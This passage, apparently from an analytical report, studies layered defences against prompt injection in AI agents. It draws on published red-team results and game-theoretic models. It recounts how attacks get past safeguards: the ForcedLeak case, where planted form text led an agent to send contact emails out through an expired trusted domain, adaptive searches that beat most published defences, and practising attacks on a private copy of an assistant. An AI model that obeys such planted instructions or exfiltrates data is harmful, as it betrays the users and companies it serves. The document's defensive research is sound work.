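Some defences protect every path at once. The same model reads web pages, emails and tool replies, so training it to ignore planted instructions can help with all of them. Let *s* be the effort of such a shared defence, and let *x*ⱼ now be the joint effort of the layers that belong to path *j* alone. If the shared defence fails independently of those layers, path *j* has a total effort of *s* + *x*ⱼ. The attacker still picks the path with the smallest total, which leaves the agent with an effective effort of

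*s* + min(*x*ⱼ).

Suppose the assistant's model resists 90% of the attacks that reach it, so that *s* is 2.30. The web path then lets through 0.01% of attacks and the tool path 2%, so an attacker with one try succeeds 2% of the time instead of 20%. The fourth web layer also missed 10% of attacks, but it didn't lower the attacker's success rate because it covered only the path the attacker was already avoiding.

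The idea is older than AI agents. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019), which is about critical infrastructure, observes that hardening individual assets can be less effective than overarching protection such as border security. The formula is also relevant to vendors' incentives to spend, since each vendor controls only its own *x*ⱼ and benefits from an *s* that somebody else provides.

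Shared effort adds in full to a path's own effort only if the shared defence fails independently of the path's other layers. If the tool path's classifier and the model fail on the same attacks, that path's effort is the larger of *s* and *x*ⱼ instead of their sum. The attacker in the example would then succeed 10% of the time. The shared defence would still set a minimum for every path, but it would no longer multiply the protection each path already had.

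A single value of *s* can also hide large differences between paths. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking enabled, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them. When resistance varies this much, the formula needs a separate value of *s* for each path and becomes min(*s*ⱼ + *x*ⱼ).

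Later models have raised shared resistance. The Decoder reports that on a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. That is a gain of about one unit of effort, which, if repeated on every path, would cut the attacker's success rate in the two-path example from 20% to about 7%. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Under the formula, that would be infinite effort, but if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the result would also be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

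A host needs test results for every path to find the weakest one, and some developers publish results for more paths than others. VentureBeat later compared developers' safety documents and found injection tests for four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and the browser) in Anthropic's documents on Opus 4.8, for one setting in OpenAI's on GPT-5.5, and for none in Google's on Gemini 3.x.

### The five-dollar domain

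An attack on Agentforce, a Salesforce platform for building business agents, is a harder test of the three models. Researchers at the security company Noma carried out the attack and described it in *ForcedLeak* (2025). Many companies use a Salesforce web form to collect enquiries from possible customers. The researchers put instructions in the form's description field, which accepts 42,000 characters. When an employee later asked the agent to check the enquiry and answer its questions, the agent also looked up the email addresses of the company's other sales contacts. It then added an image to its reply and included those email addresses in the image's URL, so that loading the image would leak them.

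The attack faced one deterministic limit, a rule on Salesforce's pages that let the browser load images only from domains on a trusted list. But one of the listed domains had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. Noma writes that getting the data out would have been impossible without this step.

Within the list, this was a weakest-link failure. The list named 22 domains or groups of domains, and an attacker needed control of only one, so securing the other 21 could not make up for the one that had expired. The expired domain may not have been the only weak entry, because the list also allowed Amazon's main cloud-hosting domain, where outsiders can rent space.

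The efforts of the layers on the path, by contrast, added up. A filter or a model that reliably rejected the planted text would have stopped the attack by itself, whereas in a weakest-link system better screening of the form would have been useless as long as the domain was for sale. Noma recommends both checks on incoming text and controls on what the agent does. Almost all of the total effort came from the trusted list, so little protection remained once someone else owned the domain and the list no longer blocked them.

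A second check of outgoing traffic wouldn't have helped either if it had relied on the same list. O'Reilly stresses that the stolen data was going to a trusted domain, so every control treated the traffic as legitimate. Checks that rely on the same mistaken assumption fail together, however good the best of them is. The developer Simon Willison, in a note also called *ForcedLeak*, describes the repair as correcting the browser's list and then adding a mechanism that stops the agent from producing links to untrusted domains. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Salesforce calling this mechanism "a crucial defense-in-depth control", but it adds depth against a lapsed domain only if its own list doesn't contain that domain.

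The case is also hard to describe with a single miss rate. Before the domain expired, the list blocked images from that address unless Salesforce's own server supplied them. Afterwards it blocked nothing that a new owner served from that address. An average over the two periods would not match the miss rate that any actual attacker faced. Browsers receive the list along with the page, so anyone with access to the product could look for lapsed domains before attempting an attack.

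### When both sides choose where to spend

In the two-path example, the defences were fixed while the attacker chose, but game theorists have also studied defenders who can move their resources. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide limited budgets among several contests and the larger allocation wins each one. In the weakest-link version, the defender has to win every contest and the attacker only one. Having *n* weak points reduces the defender's chances as much as multiplying the attacker's budget by *n*. A defender with four times the attacker's budget keeps the system safe 87.5% of the time if there is one weak point, 50% if there are four and 25% if there are eight.

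Both sides randomise because a predictable plan would be easy to exploit. The defender picks a random amount and spends it equally on every weak point, while the attacker spends everything on one point chosen at random. Each new tool that opens another path into an agent therefore weakens the defence of the existing paths, even if the new path is no weaker than they are.

*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) extends this model to a defender who protects several networks, some of them layered, and lets each side decide how much to spend. In a "best-shot" network, the attacker has to beat every target, so the network resembles a path with several layers. Each such network adds 1/*n* to the defender's exposure, where *n* is its number of targets. More layers reduce exposure because the attacker has to spend on all of them, while the defender can pick one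 at random to guard.

The two-path agent has an exposure of 1/3 + 1, or 4/3. A fourth web layer reduces it to 5/4, and a second tool layer would reduce it to 5/6. If an intact system is worth twice as much to the defender as a breach is to the attacker, the equilibrium chance of a breach is 33% with the original layers, 31% with the fourth web layer and 21% with the second tool layer. The fourth web layer has some value here because the defender can hold the web path with less effort and neither path stays permanently weaker than the other, but it is worth much less than a second tool layer.

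In Kovenock and Roberson's model, the attacker never attacks more than one network at a time and sometimes attacks none. In the earlier models they compare it with, the attacker hits every target in every network, even though one success is enough. The weaker side can win a contest by chance in those earlier models, whereas the larger force always wins in Kovenock and Roberson's. Chance plays a large part in prompt injection, and sending one more message usually takes little money or effort, so attackers may well try every path into an AI agent.

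The closest formal analogue to the shared effort *s* is in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026). The defender faces several types of attack and loses if any of them succeeds. Some defensive resources work against only one type, and others work against several. In an example with two types, the attacker has a budget of 3 for type A and 1 for type B. The defender has a specialist resource against type A and a flexible one that is fully effective against type B and 80% effective against type A.

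With 1 unit of the specialist resource and 4 of the flexible one, the formula gives the defender a 30% chance of holding out, compared with 15% if the flexible resource worked only against type B. With 10 units of the specialist resource, flexibility adds nothing, because the defender would use the whole flexible resource against type B anyway. Flexible defence is therefore most useful where specialised defence is scarce. But the defender in this game has to divide the flexible resource between the two types, while a model's resistance to planted instructions can work on every path at once.

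## Attackers who adapt to the defence

The calculations so far have treated a layer's miss rate as fixed, but an attacker who studies the layer will send different attacks from those used to test it. A layer that misses 1% of the attacks on a standard list has an effort of 4.61. If an attacker who has studied the layer gets through 95% of the time, the same layer's effort against that attacker is 0.05.

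### Three ways to adapt

Let *s*(*a*, *D*) be the probability that attack *a* succeeds against defence *D*. A fixed test averages *s* over a list of attacks written without reference to *D*. An adaptive attacker learns something about *D* and then looks for an attack with a high *s*(*a*, *D*). With unlimited time, the attacker would find the attack with the highest value. The fixed test's average can't be higher than that value, and it may be far lower.

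"Adaptive" can refer to three different advantages:

- Knowing the design. An attacker might read in a developer's documentation that the guesthouse assistant's software marks all web text with special characters, and word the white paragraph accordingly, without ever having used the assistant.
- Querying repeatedly. An attacker who posts 100 old attack texts on 100 web pages learns nothing from one to the next, but has 100 chances.
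- Optimising against responses. An attacker might install the same assistant, connect it to a spare mailbox, watch what it does with each paragraph and keep rewriting the ones that come closest to working.

Optimising requires repeated queries, but an attacker can have either of the other advantages alone. Tests differ in which advantages they allow, so two success rates for the same defence may not be comparable.

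### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, although most were first reported to have near-zero attack success rates.

The 12 defences used extra wording in the prompt, training on known attacks, classifiers, or a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Two of them mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to misuse the model, and the researchers tested the other ten against prompt injection. They had four kinds of search to choose from and used the ones they thought most likely to work on each defence:

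- Gradient search uses the model's internal numbers to work out which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attacks that come close. This attacker also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts so far, up to a limit of 800 queries.
- A contest with $20,000 in prizes let more than 500 people try.

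All four follow the same loop of proposing attacks, scoring them, keeping the best and changing them.

Two of the three prompt-based defences target prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Under the fixed attacks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat and travel tasks, the attack success rate was as low as 1%, but under evolutionary search it was above 95% for both defences. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four classifiers let through at least 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. These rates are per scenario, so an attack counts as successful if any of the queries works.

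In one test, knowing the defence's design made the attack more successful. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. On one model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON and in 95% with full knowledge of its paper and code.

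The contestants had less information because they didn't know whether a defence was in place, although they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. People and evolutionary search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. Much of the crowd's perfect score was due to its size, since the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

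Results also varied between the protected models. The table gives the share of scenarios broken on two of them, and the median number of queries before the first success.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
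| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time, even with no defence. A developer who tested a new defence on that model with that attack would have measured a miss rate of zero, whatever the defence did. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference to the search. It seems to have helped more on GPT-5 Mini, although Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would overcome that model too. PIGuard held up best, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of users' tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

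Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and they state that they did not study how hard it was to break. They gave the attacker plentiful computing power, as is usual in security research, where a defence counts as broken even if defeating it takes a day's work on rented machines. An economist would also want to know how much that day's work costs and how valuable the things the defence protects are.

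PIGuard raised the median number of queries in a successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46. This understates the extra work because the median leaves out searches that never succeeded. Whether the extra queries would deter attackers depends on how much an attempt costs and earns. Nasr and colleagues think classifiers are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, so a defence that fails their test can still prevent a good deal of harm.

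The study also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks could not have worked against them in most scenarios. Its results therefore apply to probabilistic mitigations.

### A leak rate that rose over 277 rounds

Most of the evolutionary searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer search in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. The team came from the University of Michigan and Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. They put three secrets in a model's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and had an attacking model try to extract them. The attacker had up to 500 rounds, and in each it sent ten messages and rewrote the five that had come closest. Both the attacker and the target were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. These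 were direct injections aimed at secrets in a prompt, so the results may not carry over to planted text that hijacks an agent's tools.

One of the nine set-ups, the "sandwich defence", placed security rules at the start and end of the prompt. It leaked 0.4% of the time over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277. The paper describes these figures as shares of rounds, but 0.4% of 25 rounds would be a tenth of a round. They fit shares of attacks, with one leak in 250 attacks and about 105 in 2,770. At a constant 0.4%, 2,770 attacks would have produced about 11 leaks. The 0.4% is a rough estimate because it rests on a single leak, and the true rate could have been up to about 2.2%, but even that would have produced only about 61. So the attacker was probably learning as well as persisting.

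The average does not show how the defence failed. Any reply that repeated seven consecutive words of the system prompt counted as a leak, so most leaks could have been harmless. For most of the campaign the attacker got nothing or a scrap of the instructions, then obtained the secrets in a single round. The same happened to every defence that relied on the model, and to a set-up that screened incoming messages. The screening failed in round 39, security rules in the prompt in round 49 and the sandwich defence in round 277. Each figure comes from one long run, so chance may have affected the order, but a test that stopped after 25 rounds would have missed all of these failures.

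Deep and colleagues tested output filtering, a deterministic limit in which ordinary code blocks any reply that contains a piece of the system prompt. They recorded no leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. This result is weaker than it looks, because their scoring program searched for the same strings as the filter. As they acknowledge, a reply that contained a secret in encoded or reworded form would have passed the filter and counted as no leak.

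The overlap also weakened the attacker. It worked partly by rewriting its highest-scoring attacks, but every attack against the filter scored zero. It could still study the defender's responses and try new strategies, but its score would have stayed at zero even if an encoded secret had got through. The experiment shows that code can reliably block exact copies of a known secret. An attacker who checked replies for encoded secrets would be a much harder test.

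Deep and colleagues also tested three models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed all three in a single reply after 300 rounds. Because each model attacked a copy of itself, Claude's longer resistance could partly reflect a less effective attacker.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

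If every attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 1%, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ gives an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Solving it for *n* gives the number of attempts needed to reach a success probability of *q*:

*n* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*).

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 459 attempts for a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that stops half of the remaining attacks lowers the chance per attempt to 0.5% and raises the number of attempts to 919, so a patient attacker has to work about twice as long.

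The opposite extreme from independent attempts is that each attack either always works or never does. An average success rate of 1% per attempt can then lead to very different results.

| Source of the 1% average | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 459 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 1% chance | 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% of texts always work, and the attacker keeps sending the same one | 1% | 1% | 1% |
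| 1% of texts always work, and the attacker draws a new one each time from a very large supply | 1% | 63% | 99% |
| One text in a list of 100 always works, and the attacker goes through the list | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% of targets always fall, and the attacker stays with one target | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Half of all targets fall 2% of the time, the other half never, and the attacker stays with one target | 1% | 43% | 50% |

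When *p* differs between targets, the chance of success after *n* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ over the targets. This is lower than the formula gives for the average *p*, because many successes are against targets the attacker has already broken, and a second success doesn't help an attacker who wants one particular file.

The extra successes still benefit the attacker if each falls on a different victim. Suppose an attacker sends one email to the assistants of 1,000 users. If each assistant independently has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect one success on average. If instead one email in 1,000 works on every assistant and the rest work on none, the average is still one, but the attacker has a 0.1% chance of 1,000 thefts at once. The second case is more worrying for a developer whose customers all use the same model.

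Published figures show that repeated attempts raise an attacker's success rate, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks collected by Gray Swan succeeded against that older model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time with ten and 99% with a hundred. The figures fit much better if we assume that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the rest, which gives rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%.

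The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 flattened in the same way when the model operated a graphical interface. If attempts were independent, the single-attempt rate that VentureBeat reported would give attackers a 99% chance of at least one success by the 24th attempt, but the actual rate was still below 80% after 200.

Three figures aren't enough to show that 37% of cases are immune. The attacker may have run out of ideas, in which case a better attacker would succeed in more cases.

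Retries also complicate the comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed attack on AgentDojo was a single text, while the search had up to 800 queries. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 800 would succeed in more than 99.9% of scenarios without any learning. The rise from 1% to above 95% therefore reflects both more attempts and better ones. Nasr and colleagues have separate evidence of learning. Their reinforcement-learning attacker scored poorly at first against a defence called Data Sentinel, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them.

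### What recent tests allowed the attacker

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports success rates by attempt and by scenario for several kinds of attacker. The table compares Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5, both without safeguards built specifically against prompt injection.

| Test | What the attacker had | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1,804 attacks from public contests; 1, 10 or 15 attempts | 0.1%, 0.7%, 1.0% | 0.4%, 3.6%, 4.8% |
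| Coding, earlier attacker | Training on the same 40 scenarios; 200 attempts at each | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.68% of attempts, 27 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Longer training on more varied attacks; 200 attempts at each of the 40 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 90.93% of attempts, 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | Training on the same 14 scenarios; 200 attempts at each | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 1 scenario |
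| Browser | Attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7; 10 attempts at each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 2.09% of attempts, 7 scenarios |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later and Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the card reports.

Gray Swan chose the attacks in its benchmark because they had worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The best result for another developer's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic leaves out models that the contestants had attacked directly, because a model tends to do worse against attacks tailored to it. The 1.0% is therefore the success rate of attacks developed against other models. Such results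 also go out of date, as those for Opus 5 did. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported 2.0% after 15 attempts, but the September card reported 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks.

The two coding tests come closest to isolating the effect of optimisation. Both gave the attacker, an automated system called Shade, the same 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. The earlier version of Shade had trained against older Claude models, and it succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. If those attempts had been independent, Opus 5 would be expected to withstand all 200 in fewer than one of the 40 scenarios, but it did so in 13. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded at least once in every scenario and in 90.93% of attempts overall, so the model's effort fell from 3.62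 to 0.10. The 13 scenarios had held out because the earlier attacker was limited, not because Opus 5 was immune in them.

Anthropic's additional safeguards include probes, which inspect the results of tool calls for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by four fifths, from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. The probes would therefore not have protected any of the files from an attacker with 200 tries.

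Fable 5.1's coding results come from two models, because Anthropic's software passes a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 when a classifier flags it as possibly involving a cyberattack. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were among those requests, which implies a success rate of nearly 90% against the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though the attacks in the requests passed on may also have been harder to resist. A safeguard against one danger can thus weaken the defence against another, and an attacker who knows the design can look for such cases. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, the success rate was about the same whichever model answered.

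In the browser test, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 once Anthropic switched on auto mode, which combines the probes with a second classifier that can block the agent's actions. The attacks came from work against Opus 4.7, so an attacker who practised against auto mode might do better.

### Contests and practice

Success rates per attempt in public contests look low. In the contest with 1.8 million attempts, about 3% succeeded. In a later one, 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded, again about 3%. Rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attempt.

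These averages include many weak attempts. Nasr and colleagues note that most submissions to their own contest may have come from beginners or from people resending the same attack. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the contest, but a single attempt with the strong attacks Gray Swan had collected succeeded 4.7% of the time. Real attackers can also copy the best attacks, so the higher figure is probably a better guide to what a competent attacker could do.

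Anthropic calls its coding and computer-use tests deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what they are attacking, and each further attempt increases the risk of detection. These are fair reasons not to read 90.93% as a forecast, but they apply more to attempts on the victim than to practice. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant, make 200 attempts on their own mailbox, and send the victim only the text that worked.

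An attack practised on a copy of the assistant may still fail, because the victim's assistant may have different tools, instructions and safeguards. The developer may also notice 200 similar attempts from one account. An agent that a company built for its own staff is harder to practise on, because outsiders can't buy a copy. But suppose an attack that worked on the copy has an even chance of working on the victim's assistant. One message is then as likely to succeed as at least one of 69 unpractised messages that each have an independent 1% chance, and the victim's defences have only one opportunity to detect the attacker.

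## How much a second or third layer adds

Adaptive attackers can beat most single defences, so developers stack several and hope each will catch attacks that the others miss. An extra layer adds less protection the more its misses overlap with those of the existing layers.

### The case for stacking

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* gives the most optimistic version of the argument. Solved for the number of attacks, its formula for *n* independent layers that each miss a share *p* becomes approximately

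*N* ≈ *L*/*p*ⁿ,

where *L* is the small chance of any breach that the defender accepts. Each further layer multiplies the number of attacks the stack can face by 1/*p*. In one of the paper's examples, ten layers that each miss 43% of attacks keep the chance of a breach at about one in a thousand over five attacks. Fifteen more layers of the same quality would keep it there over about 1.5 million attacks.

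Unequal layers let through even fewer attacks than equal layers with the same average miss rate. Two layers that each miss 10% let through 1%, while a layer that misses 2% and one that misses 18% together let through 0.36%.

The growth is exponential only if the attacker never learns. In a second model, the attacker has to find a way past each layer only once and can then reuse it. The attacker fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average at each layer, which is nine times if *p* is 10%. With three layers, this attacker fails 27 times on average, whereas one who never learns fails 999 times before getting past all three at once. With a fourth layer, the averages rise to 36 and 9,999.

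Against an attacker who learns from failed attempts, extra layers mainly give the defender more chances to notice the attack. Suppose the defender notices 5% of failed attempts and then repairs every layer the attacker has broken. If breaking three layers takes 27 failures, the attacker goes unnoticed 25% of the time. Adding a fourth layer raises the number of failures to 36 and lowers that chance to 16%. Keeping three layers but noticing 10% of failures would lower it further, to 6%. A host that silently discards blocked injections gets none of this benefit.

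Both models assume that a way past one layer doesn't help with the next.

### When layers miss the same attacks

For two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the joint miss rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the layers fail independently, ρ is zero and only the product remains. Two layers that each miss 10% then let through 1%. If ρ is 0.4, they let through 4.6%.

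The second layer misses 10% of all attacks but 46% of those that got past the first. It therefore adds 0.78 units of effort to the path instead of 2.30. In the best-shot case, where ρ is 1, it adds nothing.

Layers can have correlated failures without sharing code or training data. Suppose one attack in five is hard to recognise, and two unrelated layers each miss 46% of the hard attacks and 1% of the easy ones. Suppose also that they fail independently among attacks of the same difficulty. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall, and both miss the same 4.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.36.

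Correlations are hard to compare when the layers differ in strength. If one layer misses 2% of attacks and the other misses 20%, ρ can't exceed 0.29. At that maximum, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection even though the correlation looks modest. The share of remaining attacks that a new layer stops is easier to interpret.

### Model judges and written rules

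Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how far such failures coincide in checks on an agent's actions. The test set contained 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. One of the five layers was a set of 174 written rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic's Claude family.

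| Stack | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus judges | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet judges | 10.5%, 10.5%, 17.0% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| Rules and Opus judge | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The Haiku and Opus judges each let through 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, and 29 of these were the same actions. The correlation between their misses was about 0.43, close to the 0.4 in the example above. A third judge, Sonnet, caught only three of the 29 that both had missed. The written rules, by contrast, caught 52 of the 59 actions that Opus missed (88%), about the same share as they caught of dangerous actions in general.

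Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three sets of actions, and it overlapped with the other judges about as much as the Claude judges overlapped with one another.

Yang compares stacks by their number of equivalent layers. This is how many independent layers, each with the stack's average miss rate (a geometric mean), would produce the measured joint miss rate. It equals the stack's joint effort divided by the average effort of its layers. The Haiku and Opus judges each have an effort of 2.25 and their joint effort is 2.96, so the pair is worth 1.32 layers. The rules and the Opus judge are worth 2.06 layers, slightly more than two, because their misses overlapped a little less than expected by chance.

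The count is lowest when the weaker layers add nothing. That minimum is 1 for two equally strong layers, but 1.42 for layers that miss 2% and 20% of attacks, so a count of 1.42 for the unequal pair would be no evidence that the weaker layer helps.

The results also depend on how the evaluator counts a verdict of "review", which refers the action to a person. The OpenAI judge referred 47 of the dangerous actions. Its miss rate across all the dangerous actions is 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't, so a company without reviewers would greatly overrate the judge if it relied on the lower figure. When referrals count as misses, any two of the four main judges are worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rules plus one judge are worth 1.86 to 2.09.

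### Why a better layer can add nothing

A layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds. For each of the four possible stacks of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that the stack missed but a further layer caught. With referrals counted as misses, the totals across the four stacks were 22 for a fourth judge and 86 for the written rules.

An extra set of rules for cloud services then cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The total stayed at 86, because every three-judge stack had already caught all the actions that the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, still caught nine that the judges had missed.

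A vendor can therefore improve a product's score without making its customers any safer. A host would learn more by collecting the attacks that get through its current stack and testing the new layer on them.

The good result for rules has several limits. Most of the test actions came from sets that the rules' developers had used to tune or extend them. The rule layer missed 53% of the 87 dangerous actions from a set the rules weren't written for. On another research team's collection of risky commands, every layer missed most cases, and the misses of paired rules and judges were slightly closer to complete overlap than to independence. On the main data, Yang detected no correlation between rules and judges, but a formal test could not establish that they were independent.

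Most importantly, no attacker adapted to the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rule layer then adds nothing, and the pair misses whatever the judge misses. For the Opus judge, the miss rate would be 10.5% on the fixed test, and higher if the attacker had also studied the judge.

### Seven safeguards against an adaptive attacker

In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) did use an adaptive attacker. They protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, with seven safeguards, and repeated the tests on Llama 2, from the same year. An automated search tried to make Vicuna answer 100 harmful requests by recombining the sentences that framed each one. These attacks were jailbreaks, so the success rates may not carry over to prompt injection or to current models, but the measurement problems probably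 do.

The study separates three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- whether two safeguards, attacked separately, fail on the same harmful requests;
- whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt;
- how often an attack on the assembled stack succeeds.

When the search attacked the safeguards separately, it succeeded 65% to 75% of the time against six of them and 3% of the time against the seventh, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers. The six weaker safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, with pairwise correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. This isn't good evidence that they share a weakness, because two runs of the same search against the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, largely since some requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.03, which is well within the noise.

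The figures would be misleading without the baseline. The search succeeded 74% of the time against the unprotected model. If we treat two such runs as two layers, the two-layer formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 67%. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore appear to lower the attacker's success rate by seven percentage points.

The opposite mistake is possible when defenses are tested on identical prompts. The results for a filter that looks for improbable text and a probe that reads the model's early layers were perfectly correlated because neither blocked any of the 800 attack prompts, so both passed on the model's own answers. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800.

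Alotaibi and colleagues left the guard model out of the combined stack because almost nothing got through with it included, which left little to compare. Attacks on the other six safeguards together succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the strongest of them alone. When attacked separately, all six had failed on the same 47% of requests, so the stack stopped fewer attacks than those results would have predicted. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and none resisted better than its stronger member alone.

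The paper attributes the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the search may explain much of it. For three of the four pairs of safeguards, the predicted rate was 65% to 67%, about what two runs with no safeguards would give. The measured rate was 72% to 76%, about the same as against the unprotected model.

The guard model gave little measurable protection against the second attacker that Alotaibi and colleagues tried, a language model that read each reply and reworded the request. This attacker succeeded 19% of the time against the guard and 22% of the time with no safeguards. In tests with the first attacker, the guard had seemed to add more protection than everything else in the stack, even though that attacker tried a median of 720 prompts per request, compared with 24 for the second. The second attacker reworded requests until the guard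 classified them as harmless, whereas the first left the request recognisable inside an elaborate frame.

Yang cites an earlier version of this study, which reported positive correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 for all fifteen measurable pairs as proof that layers fail together. In that version, safeguards that blocked nothing could replay the same search, which made their failures look alike. The later version gave each search its own random seed and added the no-safeguard baseline. The correction removes some of Yang's support from the study, but it doesn't affect the 5.2% for two judges, which is a direct count of fixed actions that both let through.

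### What extra layers cost

Layers whose errors are independent stop more attacks than layers that make the same errors, but they also block more legitimate requests. A stack blocks a request if any one of its layers does, so two layers that each wrongly block 5% of legitimate requests together block 9.75% if their errors are independent, and only 5% if they make the same errors.

Alotaibi and colleagues also tested their seven safeguards on 100 harmless counterparts of the harmful requests. Used alone, each safeguard led to refusals of 8% to 39% of these requests, and 60% were refused with at least one of the safeguards. All seven together refused 83%, including 23 requests that went through with each safeguard on its own. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or its surrounding instructions, which affects how the model answers and what the other safeguards receive.

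Defences against prompt injection interact in similar ways. In the DefenseComposer experiments, Chen and colleagues tested 13 defences on AgentDojo, in 65 combinations of one to four layers, and compared them with an undefended agent. The table gives the success rate per attempt for fixed attacks and the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Layers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed | Tokens used, relative to no defence |
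|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% | 1.00 |
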